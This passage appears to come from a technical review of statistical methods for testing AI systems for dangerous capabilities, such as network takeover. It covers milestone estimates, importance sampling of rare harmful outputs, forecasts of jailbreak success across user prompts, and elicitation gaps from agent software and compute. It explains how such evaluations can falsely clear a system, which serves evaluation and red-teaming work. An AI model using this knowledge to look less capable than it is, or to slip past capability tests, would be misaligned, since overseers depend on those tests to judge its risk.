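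Full CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than the standard method. When the evaluator drew tasks uniformly and made no predictions, 62% to 82% of that saving remained, so most of it came from a more efficient calculation rather than adaptive choice.

CELEUS also reduces only the amount of grading, not the number of trials, because it needs the tested model's output on every task in the pool before it starts. It therefore suits a benchmark where answers are cheap to generate and human graders are expensive. With simulated network attacks at $80 each, the evaluator would have paid for every attempt before CELEUS started.

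The e-process makes the intervals more reliable. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, nominal 95% intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups tasks according to the results so far, missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. However, the experiments checked only a grid of possible averages, a shortcut that the proof does not cover. *CELEUS* also describes a more cautious calculation that the proof covers, and a safety claim should use that one.

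### From the pool to other tasks of the same kind

A bound on the pool average says nothing yet about tasks outside the pool. CELEUS treats this as a separate source of error and splits α between the two. In the experiments, 2.5% covered the error from grading only part of the pool, and 2.5% covered the difference between the pool and the wider population of tasks. The second part adds a margin on each side of the interval, taken from Hoeffding's inequality:

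margin = √(ln(2/0.025) / (2N)).

N is the size of the whole pool, so grading more answers does not shrink the margin. The formula also has to hold for the most variable case, a success rate near 50%, so the margin is much wider than necessary when successes are rare. The last column below gives the exact bound, with the same 2.5% error, for a system that fails every task in the pool.

| Tasks in the pool | Hoeffding margin (percentage points) | Exact upper bound if every task fails |
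|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.5 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.04% |

With 200 tasks, CELEUS cannot show that the success rate on the wider population is below 10%, even if the system fails all of them. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 22,000 tasks. Few dangerous-capability benchmarks are close to that size, so to make a claim about the wider population, an evaluator would do better to run the whole pool and use the exact bound.

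Wu and colleagues add the two sources of error into a single variance instead of splitting α between them. This gives a narrower interval but again relies on the bell-curve approximation. Both approaches assume that the pool is an independent random sample of the population, an assumption that fails for a hand-picked set of tasks.

### Why uniform random choice is hard to beat

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) also builds a confidence sequence for the pool average, using predictions learned from earlier models. Unlike CELEUS, its method needs the new model to answer only the questions drawn. The paper compares two ways of betting against each possible average. One uses a likelihood ratio based on the predictions, and the other bets on the weighted estimate.

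They identify two reasons why the intervals narrow slowly. The first is poor predictions, which hurt the likelihood ratio most because its bets are based directly on them. The second is uneven selection, which mainly hurts bets on the weighted estimate. If the evaluator rarely draws some question, a success on it would produce an enormous estimate, so the bettor has to keep every stake small enough to avoid losing everything if that happens.

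Under Hsu and Shekhar's limit on stakes, the evaluator may need many more tests if the selection rule can make some questions very unlikely to be chosen. Suppose all the predictions are zero and the evaluator wants to rule out an average score of 10%. With uniform choice, an evaluator who always bets the maximum reaches $20 after 59 straight failures. If the selection rule allows some question's chance to fall to a twentieth of the uniform level, reaching $20 takes 628 straight failures.

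In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, with pools of 500 questions, no selection rule was best in every setting, but uniform choice with bets on the weighted estimate was always competitive. With these bets, uniform choice beat their adaptive rule even when the bettor knew every true success rate, so poor predictions cannot fully explain why the adaptive rule did worse. The simulations also use a grid, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that the grid version of the method does not have a guaranteed error rate in general.

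Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found a similar result in a setting where items arrive in a fixed order and the evaluator decides which to label. On survey data, labelling at a constant rate gave slightly narrower intervals than a rule that put half its weight on the prediction model's uncertainty. They also prove that, under a standard learning method, the labelling probability converges to a constant. The proof covers only rules that ignore the current item, so it does not rule out a benefit from using that item.

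Another reason is that clever selection reduces the error only slightly when the predictions are good. In the four-task example with good predictions, the typical error is 17 points for the lopsided draw, 16 for a uniform draw, and 15 for the best possible selection rule. Selection matters more when the predictions are badly wrong on a few tasks and the evaluator knows which ones, but the evaluator could then usually correct the predictions.

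Adaptive choice can still improve on uniform choice. The revised Pro-Active Inference did so on five of the seven datasets where its intervals were reliable, including both sets of language-model benchmarks. It did worse than uniform choice on the other two, where updating the predictions during testing had made them less accurate. For a safety test, uniform choice with fixed predictions seems the sensible default, because it is simpler to audit and performs nearly as well.

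### When a low average hides reliable success

All these methods bound an average score, which may be the wrong quantity. Suppose a pool of 1,000 cyber tasks includes ten network takeovers, and a system succeeds at all ten but fails everything else, for an average of 1%. An evaluator could correctly report with 95% confidence that the average is below 2%, even though the system can reliably take over a network.

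Adaptive choice can make such an isolated ability harder to find. In 200 uniform draws, the evaluator would draw none of the ten takeover tasks about 13% of the time. If earlier models had failed every takeover task, FAQ would predict failure and draw those tasks at close to its minimum probability, so it would draw none of them about 90% of the time.

The evaluator can avoid this by defining the pool more narrowly. If the threshold concerns network takeovers, the pool should contain only network takeovers, and if there are just ten of them, the system should attempt them all. If there are several kinds of dangerous task, the evaluator can test each kind separately and clear the system only if it passes every test. This does not require a stricter α for each test, because a system that is dangerous in one respect would be wrongly cleared only if it passed the test for that capability. With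 five kinds of task and a 10% threshold for each, the minimum is 5 × 29 = 145 clean trials, compared with 29 for the overall average.

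## Inferring rare successes from easier evidence

Showing directly that a success rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence, takes 299 consecutive failures. Several methods are meant to establish a rate that low with far fewer attempts at the task itself. The evaluator measures something easier, such as success on simpler tasks, on parts of the task, or by a modified version of the system, and calculates the rare success rate from it. Each calculation depends on an assumption about how the easier evidence relates to the hard task. When these assumptions are wrong, the system usually looks safer than it is.

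### From easy tasks to one hard task

Suppose a system attempts 45 tasks matched to its ability, and the one-parameter IRT model puts that ability at 0 with a standard error of 0.3. The one-sided 95% upper bound on ability is then about 0.49. On a task of difficulty 5, a system with that ability succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^(5 − 0.49)) = 1.1%.

Getting the same bound directly would take about 270 failures. The smaller number comes from assuming that the hard task has a discrimination of 1, like the easy ones.

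| Discrimination of the hard task | Upper bound from the 45 easy tasks | Direct failures needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 274 |
| 0.7 | 4.1% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 31 |

If an evaluator cannot rule out a discrimination of 0.5, their 45 trials give the same bound that 31 direct failures would have given without relying on any curve.

Results on easy tasks cannot reveal this error. The chance of passing an easy task depends only on the system's ability and that task's own difficulty and discrimination, so any value of the hard task's discrimination fits those results equally well. Even if the evaluator ran enough easy tasks to know that the ability was exactly 0, the one-parameter model would predict a 0.7% success rate on the hard task, while the true rate with a discrimination of 0.7 would be 2.9%. To estimate the hard task's discrimination, the evaluator needs results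 on that task from systems that sometimes pass it, and there may be no such systems.

The hard task's difficulty is uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian model METR's data by letting each task's difficulty vary around an average that depends on how long the task takes people. This variation raises the average success rate on hard tasks, because an unexpectedly easy task adds more successes than an unexpectedly hard one removes. If tasks with a nominal difficulty of 5 vary with a standard deviation of 1, the 1.1% bound rises to 1.7% for the average such task.

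Extrapolating a time horizon to longer tasks has the same weakness. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes alternatives to METR's logistic curve. Toby Ord proposed a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, which gives each agent a half-life. Later analyses fitted Weibull curves, in which the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, with a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. These curves can have the same 50% horizon but give very different success rates for a task ten times as long.

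| Curve | Predicted success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 1 | 9% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 0.4% |
| Constant risk per minute | 0.1% |

Even the right curve would describe only the average long task. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out, a falling risk of failure could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, or only that tasks differ in difficulty and the runs that have not yet failed are increasingly those on easier tasks. Results from a range of tasks cannot separate these explanations, which imply different success rates on a particular task.

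### Multiplying success rates over milestones

Evidence from parts of the dangerous task itself seems more relevant than evidence from easier tasks. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods based on parts of the task, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both.

The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each step as if it had already completed the earlier ones, using either a human-written solution or a copy of a run that got that far. The estimated success rate is the product

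P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2).

Suppose Heron has to break into a network, gain administrator rights and then spread to every machine. If it passes these milestones 25%, 20% and 20% of the time, it completes all three in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who ran 100 complete attempts would see no successes 37% of the time. If the evaluator instead runs each milestone 100 times and multiplies the pass rates, the estimate is typically off by a third of a percentage point. Getting the same precision from complete attempts would take nearly 900 of them. If each milestone is a third of the work, the 300 shorter runs take about as much work as 100 full-length attempts. Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate never has a larger variance than the estimate from complete attempts when each milestone is run as many times as the complete task.

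They also tested the method on ten tasks, many adapted from the GAIA benchmark, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were highly sequential, which should favour the method. When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was above the interval on seven tasks. On a task about quantities of freon, the agent got the right answer 91% of the time, but the milestone estimate was 56%. On a scavenger hunt through folders, the measured rate was 79% and the estimate was 39%.

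Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which is well within the sampling error of 100 runs. But the large misses occurred because the agent reached the answer by skipping a milestone or taking the milestones in another order. Suppose Heron takes over the network in another 1% of attempts by finding a stored administrator password, which lets it skip the second milestone. Its true success rate is then 2%, but the milestone estimate settles at 1%, however many runs the evaluator adds. More capable agents may find more such routes, which could make the error larger.

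Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the statistics of rare events, where subset simulation and multilevel splitting also multiply conditional probabilities. These methods replace fixed milestones with a score that measures how close a sample is to the event. The software keeps the highest-scoring samples, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this at higher and higher thresholds. Multiplying the fractions of samples that pass each threshold gives an estimate of the event's probability.

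Several teams have since applied the idea to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for prompts that lead to increasingly severe behaviour, and *SCARCE* (2026) combines splitting with anytime-valid inference to estimate how likely a jailbreak is across a population of users. A score can cover several routes to the same result, as long as it rises along all of them. If a score for network takeovers measured progress only towards administrator rights, it would discard the runs in which Heron was searching for a password.

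### From one attempt to a campaign

Because an attacker can try more than once, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what failures at milestones prove about a series of attempts. It reanalyses a four-milestone task from the DeepMind study, on which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone. From each model's 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues had calculated a Bayesian upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability that a single complete attempt would succeed.

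What 40 failures show about a campaign depends on how much progress the attacker loses when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failures support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as an attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the same claim holds for only 10 attempts. The limit is lower because the agent then needs to pass each of the four milestones only once, rather than all four in a row. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the real target would let an intruder resume where it failed.

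Multiplication makes the milestone evidence look extremely strong. Forty failed complete attempts would bound the chance of success at 8.8% with 97.5% confidence. If the 40 failures were instead spread over four milestones, the bound on one uninterrupted success would be 8.8% to the fourth power, or about 0.006%. By the same reasoning, five failures at each of Heron's three milestones would put the chance of a complete takeover below 1% at 95% confidence, which would otherwise require 299 failed complete attempts.

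These bounds require that an agent never has a better chance at a milestone during a real attack than it had in the test. Consider a system that can do the entire task but refuses in 91% of runs. It would pass about 9% of the tests at each milestone, and it would fail all 40 about 2.5% of the time. But it either refuses or cooperates for a whole run, so it completes the task in 9% of attempts rather than 0.006%. Without some limit on how the steps can depend on each other, testing milestones offers no gain over testing complete attempts.

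Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this requirement the "transport assumption" and stress that the milestone tests do not check it. An evaluator could check part of it by comparing runs that reach a milestone on their own with runs that start there. But when the agent has failed every run, there are no such runs to compare.

### Putting a number on an expert's help

When an agent keeps failing a milestone, Phuong and colleagues turn to their other method, expert best-of-N. At each step the model generates N possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first continuation that seems to make progress. If that is number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

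1 / (i × (i + 1)),

which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The idea is that choosing a less probable continuation gives the agent more information.

The factor is at most 1/2, even when almost any continuation would work. In one of the ten tasks, the agent had to double a number repeatedly, through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%, the value for eight first choices in a row, (1/2)^8. On the freon task, the estimate was 0.2%, while the actual success rate was 91%. All ten estimates were too low, even though Højmark and colleagues left failed expert runs out of the averages, which could only raise the estimates.

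A better formula for i would not solve the problem. Adding a trivial step to a task, such as printing a greeting, halves the estimate without making the task noticeably harder. With enough trivial steps, an easy task gets the same score as a hard one, so no conversion from the score to a success rate can be right for both. An expert's notes on where the agent needed help may still be useful, but the calculated probability should not be used to support a claim that an agent lacks a capability.

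### Sampling from a modified model

Expert best-of-N is a faulty version of importance sampling, an established way to estimate rare events. The evaluator samples from a modified system that produces the event more often, then gives each result the weight

probability under the original system / probability under the modified system.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in 10,000 tries and a modified version gives it half the time. An evaluator can estimate the original model's rate from the modified model's samples by weighting each occurrence by its original probability divided by its modified probability, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples, the modified model gives the answer about 250 times, so the weighted average is about one in 10,000. This is the same correction as dividing by a task's chance of selection in an adaptive test.

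*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used the method to search for inputs that lead a small model to a chosen word. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead keep the input fixed and estimate how often random variation leads to a harmful answer. They adjust the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

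Testing each request only once missed much of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was sampled once, but to 74% at least once when each was sampled 10,000 times. Small changes in wording mattered even more. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings. A precise estimate for one prompt therefore gives little assurance about other prompts.

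Importance sampling requires that the modified system can produce every output that the original can, and in practice it must produce them often enough to be sampled. Suppose a modified Heron takes over the network in half its runs, almost always by the expected route, and uses the stored password only once in 100,000 runs. In 1,000 runs, the evaluator has a 99% chance of never seeing the password route. The estimate is then about 1%, half the true rate, and looks stable. If the route does appear, its weight of 1,000 pushes the estimate above 100%. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every individual estimate is too low.

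Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They train the modified model to make the event more likely while limiting how far it departs from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. The tests used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error still averaged a factor of about 16.

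Long agent runs are harder because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by just 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single answers from models without extended reasoning.

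Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling over inputs often missed the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Their own splitting method was usually the most accurate on small models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tended to overestimate did better. The second comparison is the relevant one for a safety decision, because an evaluator may not mind an estimate that is too high.

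Importance sampling is also difficult to use for capability testing because making a model more willing to answer does not make it better at attacking networks. The evaluator would need a modified agent that succeeds more often but otherwise behaves like the original. If such an agent exists, its success rate may matter more than the original's.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer can test a model on a thousand prompts, while users may send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst of the users' prompts is to produce a given behaviour. They measure this likelihood, called the elicitation probability, for each test prompt and extrapolate from the highest values.

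Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Under this fit, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor.

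Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability, p, of 0.001%, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.01%. With this tenfold increase in the number of prompts, −ln p falls by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase, the forecast probability is 0.06% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.28% for the worst in 100,000.

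Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, forecasting from at most 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value for the worst prompt 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the figure for those within a factor of ten, the forecasts that missed by more were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Because the forecasts were too low about a third of the time and had no stated margin of error, they cannot serve as upper bounds.

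Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that requires no repeated sampling. The chance of any useful answer is higher. Angell and colleagues replaced the single-sentence probability with importance-sampling estimates and accurately predicted the worst case among unseen rewordings. But the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for the forecast, so this was a mild test of extrapolation.

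The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that reliably works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including it, while 100,000 prompts from users have an 86% chance. If the test misses the trick, the ten highest scores contain no sign of it. An attacker who adapts to the model makes such surprises more likely, and Jones and colleagues did not test that case.

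Ten points are also very few for judging the shape of a tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated how quickly highly toxic outputs of language models become rarer as toxicity increases. With 2,000 prompts, of which 100 were extreme enough to use, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the shape parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The fit to the smaller sample had passed standard checks, so passing them is weak evidence that an extrapolation is sound.

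*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that forecasts of its worst risk scores become more accurate. This could make the assumption more nearly true for the kind of task used in training, but other tasks would need separate tests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* extrapolates success over repeated attempts at benchmark problems by fitting a beta distribution to the problems' success rates. Its forecast for very many attempts depends on success rates close to zero, which are hard to measure with only a few attempts per problem.

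### One network takeover, estimated five ways

Heron succeeds 2% of the time, and half of those successes use a route the evaluator did not foresee. Suppose the IRT scale puts Heron's ability at 0 and the takeover's difficulty at 5, and each of the three milestones takes four steps. The table compares the methods by the estimate each would typically reach with plenty of data.

| Method | Estimated success rate | Assumption that fails |
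|---|---|---|
| Complete attempts | 2% | None |
| IRT from easier tasks | 0.7% | The takeover has a discrimination of 1 (it would have to be 0.78) |
| Milestones | 1% | Every takeover passes all three milestones |
| Expert best-of-N | At most 0.02% | The factor for each step equals the chance of progress |
| Importance sampling | About 1% | The modified agent uses every route often enough |

If the threshold were 1.5%, all four shortcuts would put Heron below it. More data would correct only the importance sampling estimate, once the sample was large enough to include the password route regularly.

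An extreme-value forecast would instead estimate, for example, how often Heron succeeds with the best of 100,000 differently worded instructions. If the best of 100 gave a 10% success rate and the best of 1,000 gave 16%, the forecast for the best of 100,000 would be about 31%. But measuring 1,000 wordings with 100 attempts each would take 100,000 complete attempts, so the method suits short answers much better than long attacks.

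The estimate can also be too high. A human-written starting point may be better than anything Heron would have produced, which inflates its success rate at the next milestone, and a takeover with a discrimination above 1 would be harder for Heron than the IRT model predicts. These errors cause false alarms, whereas missed routes, shared causes of success, a discrimination below the assumed value and unforeseen prompts make false clearance more likely. An estimate above the threshold is therefore a good reason to investigate, but one below it is only as reliable as the evidence for the assumption behind it.

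Gathering that evidence can take as many attempts as the method saves. An evaluator would need about 1,300 complete attempts to tell whether the true rate is 1%, as the milestone estimate suggests, or 2%, with α at 5% and β at 10%.

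## Capability as the best performance that can be elicited

Even with 1,300 complete attempts, an evaluator would learn Heron's success rate on network takeovers only for the elicitation method they used. If the standard tools gave 26 successes, the upper bound would be 2.8%, well below the regulator's 10% threshold. Another 10,000 attempts with the standard tools would move the bound closer to 2% but would not measure Heron's 40% success rate with the strongest known method.

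The success rate under elicitation method m is p_m. An attacker will use the best method they can find, so the capability that matters for safety is the largest p_m among the methods within an attacker's reach. A lower bound on the success rate of one of these methods is therefore also a lower bound on capability, but an upper bound on one method's rate does not limit the rates of the others. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration.

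Testing several methods supports a claim about those methods only. If each of ten methods fails 29 times in a row, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that all ten success rates are below 10%. This takes 290 trials. Drawing a method at random for every trial takes fewer trials but bounds only the average success rate over methods. After 59 failures in a row, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that this average is below 5%, but one method in fifty could still work every time.

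### How much effort to assume

Shah and colleagues aim for the score a model could reach with the effort a motivated bad actor would put in. They acknowledge that further improvement is always possible, so there is no natural stopping point, and they leave open how much effort is appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that ties the effort to the resources of the attackers in each threat model. The assessment supports this link but raises the question of what resources the developer assumes those attackers have.

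*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that developers may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for misuse. A developer can give its evaluators an advantage over the public by providing them with fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. The evaluators lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify such a claim for a system that might cause harm on its own.

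### Gains from agent software, prompts and further training

Some early cyber evaluations missed most of what the models could do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives the example of InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. GPT-4o's published success rate on it was at most 40%. Another team raised the rate to 92% with five weeks of work.

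Petrov and Volkov also invited AI teams to two public hacking contests. In the second, four agents attempted the same 62 challenges and solved 20, 5, 3 and 2 of them. The three weaker agents came from Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research. Their software could not properly interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If the challenges were a random sample, an evaluator who saw only the weakest agent would calculate an upper bound of 9.8% on the success rate and conclude that it was below a 10% threshold, although the best agent solved 32%. The agents may have used different models, so software may not explain the whole difference.

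The time spent on elicitation is a poor guide to whether it was good enough. In the earlier contest, one team spent about 500 hours on its agent and another spent 17, and both solved 19 of 20 challenges.

Controlled studies from 2026 mostly find that agent software has smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models with three widely used coding agents and repeated many runs unchanged to measure chance variation in scores. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching agent software changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same software. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), agent software explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research tasks and found that each model's best score from three runs differed by at most 0.035 between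 kinds of agent software.

These studies compare finished products, mostly on the kind of work they were built for. They show that good coding agents usually perform about equally well, but not how much a specialist could gain on an unusual task. In Liu and Han's tests, however, the agent software OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the best software for one model is also the best for the next.

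In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found larger gaps on general-assistant tasks. Across three kinds of agent software, Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions varied by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if attempts that hit a technical fault count as failures. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their software, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most on those questions. The simplest software also had different tools and prompts from the other two, so the study cannot separate the effects of prompts, tools and structure. Wording alone can have a large effect, as it did when researchers reworded a harmful request to Phi-4.

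Less public evidence exists on how much fine-tuning adds to dangerous-capability scores. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends fine-tuning as a check on whether other elicitation was adequate, but acknowledges that fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a latent capability. The gain may also depend on the agent software the model runs in. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one agent's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another agent. An evaluator who trains a model with one set of tools and tests it with another could lose much of the gain from training.

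According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have used agent software to elicit greater cyber capabilities from some models than pre-release tests had measured.

### Gains from larger computing budgets

The computing budget is easier to study because the evaluator can raise it in steps while keeping everything else fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) does this for six models on five benchmarks, and also analyses existing AISI data from two cyber tests.

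| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
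| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by a further 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. Hackers usually find out at once whether an exploit worked, so a cyber test that withholds this feedback may understate what an attacker could achieve.

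AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At a steady gain per doubling, that model would cross a 10% threshold before 4 million tokens. The larger budget is often affordable. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so 29 runs would cost about $290.

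An evaluator can plot the success rate against the budget and see where it levels off. This works poorly when there are no successes to plot. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have seen a flat line at zero and might have taken it for a plateau.

### Auditing with two opposing hypotheses

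Evaluators can't test every method, so they try something, look at the results and move towards whatever seems promising. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what evaluators can prove with such a search. They study reliability, and their auditor looks for a kind of input that an AI system handles badly.

They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. The "model's null hypothesis" is that no failure mode exists:

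V(S) ≥ q for every subgroup S with a share of at least ε,

where V(S) is the average score on S. The "auditor's null hypothesis" is that the auditor's own search will find a failure mode within a budget of m trials. Formally, from some trial no later than m onwards, every subgroup the search selects has an average score below q.

The auditor tests each hypothesis with an e-process, the running total of a bet at fair odds. On every trial, the search selects a subgroup, the software draws a random input from it, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. If q is 80% and the auditor bets as if the selected subgroup's true score were 50%, a wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the hypothesis is true, every subgroup the auditor is allowed to choose scores at least 80%, so the bet makes no profit on average, whatever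 the auditor's reasons for choosing it. In a subgroup that really scores 50%, Wald's formula gives an average of about 13 trials to turn $1 into $20 and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

The most powerful version in the experiments adjusts the bet as results come in. It also splits the money between many possible starting points, because a search may take a while to find anything.

The opposite bet, against the auditor's hypothesis, is that the selected subgroups score above q, and it starts only at trial m. If q is 80% and the auditor bets on a score of 95%, each right answer multiplies the money by 0.95/0.8 = 1.19, and 18 in a row reach $20. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier is useless. Before trial m, any valid test has at most an α chance of rejecting the auditor's hypothesis, even when it is false, because the auditor might still find a failure mode in the remaining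 trials.

The two hypotheses cannot both be true, but they can both be false.

| Situation | "No failure mode exists" | "My search will find one" |
|---|---|---|
| There is no failure mode | True | False |
| There is one and the search finds it | False | True |
| There is one and the search misses it | False | False |

When the search misses a failure mode, the audit can reject the auditor's hypothesis and pass the system without any statistical error. Readers could easily mistake this correct result about the search for a result about the system.

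Zhou and colleagues prove that this gap closes if the search is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the scores of the subgroups the search selects eventually settle below q. The two hypotheses then become exact opposites as m grows without limit, so passing the audit implies that no failure mode exists. An auditor can meet the condition by sampling inputs at random and learning to predict which ones the system gets wrong. The theorem does not specify how large m has to be, so it does not provide the full guarantee for any audit with a finite budget.

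In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a set of advanced science questions to simulate a system that was weak in chemistry. A search that was given the weak subgroup in advance could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 observations. Searches that had to find the subgroup did better than fixed sampling plans, which often missed the weakness and passed the system.

They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its output matched the human annotations 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive search learned to focus on the weak categories without access to the category labels.

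Zhou and colleagues report that an audit can reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. This applies when the auditor is proving a weakness and already has a good idea of where to look. Audits with better searches took substantially longer to pass a sound system, because those searches were better at finding its least accurate subgroups.

### From weak subgroups to dangerous capabilities

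To apply this to a dangerous capability, the evaluator can treat success at the task as the target event and a class of attempts as a subgroup. One such class might be all attempts to take over a network with a particular set of tools. One hypothesis is then that no sizeable class of attempts has a success rate above p0, and the other is that the evaluator's search will settle on such a class within m trials.

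Flagging Heron could be quick. If the search settles on the strongest method and the evaluator bets on a 40% success rate, each success multiplies the money by four and each failure by two-thirds. With a 10% threshold, reaching $20 takes about ten attempts on average. Clearing a system takes much longer. If m is 100, the first 99 results do not count towards clearance, and the evaluator then needs 29 straight failures, or 128 attempts in total. Even then, the evaluator has shown only that this search had not settled on a method that works at least 10% of the time.

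The translation is imperfect, mainly because a company can describe the mix of inputs its system receives, but there is no natural mix of elicitation methods. A trick that one team in a thousand would think of falls below any reasonable ε, so the audit is designed to ignore it, even though an attacker who knows the trick could use it to elicit the capability. Consistency is also impossible because, although random sampling eventually covers every sizeable subgroup of known inputs, no list of elicitation methods includes those that nobody has invented.

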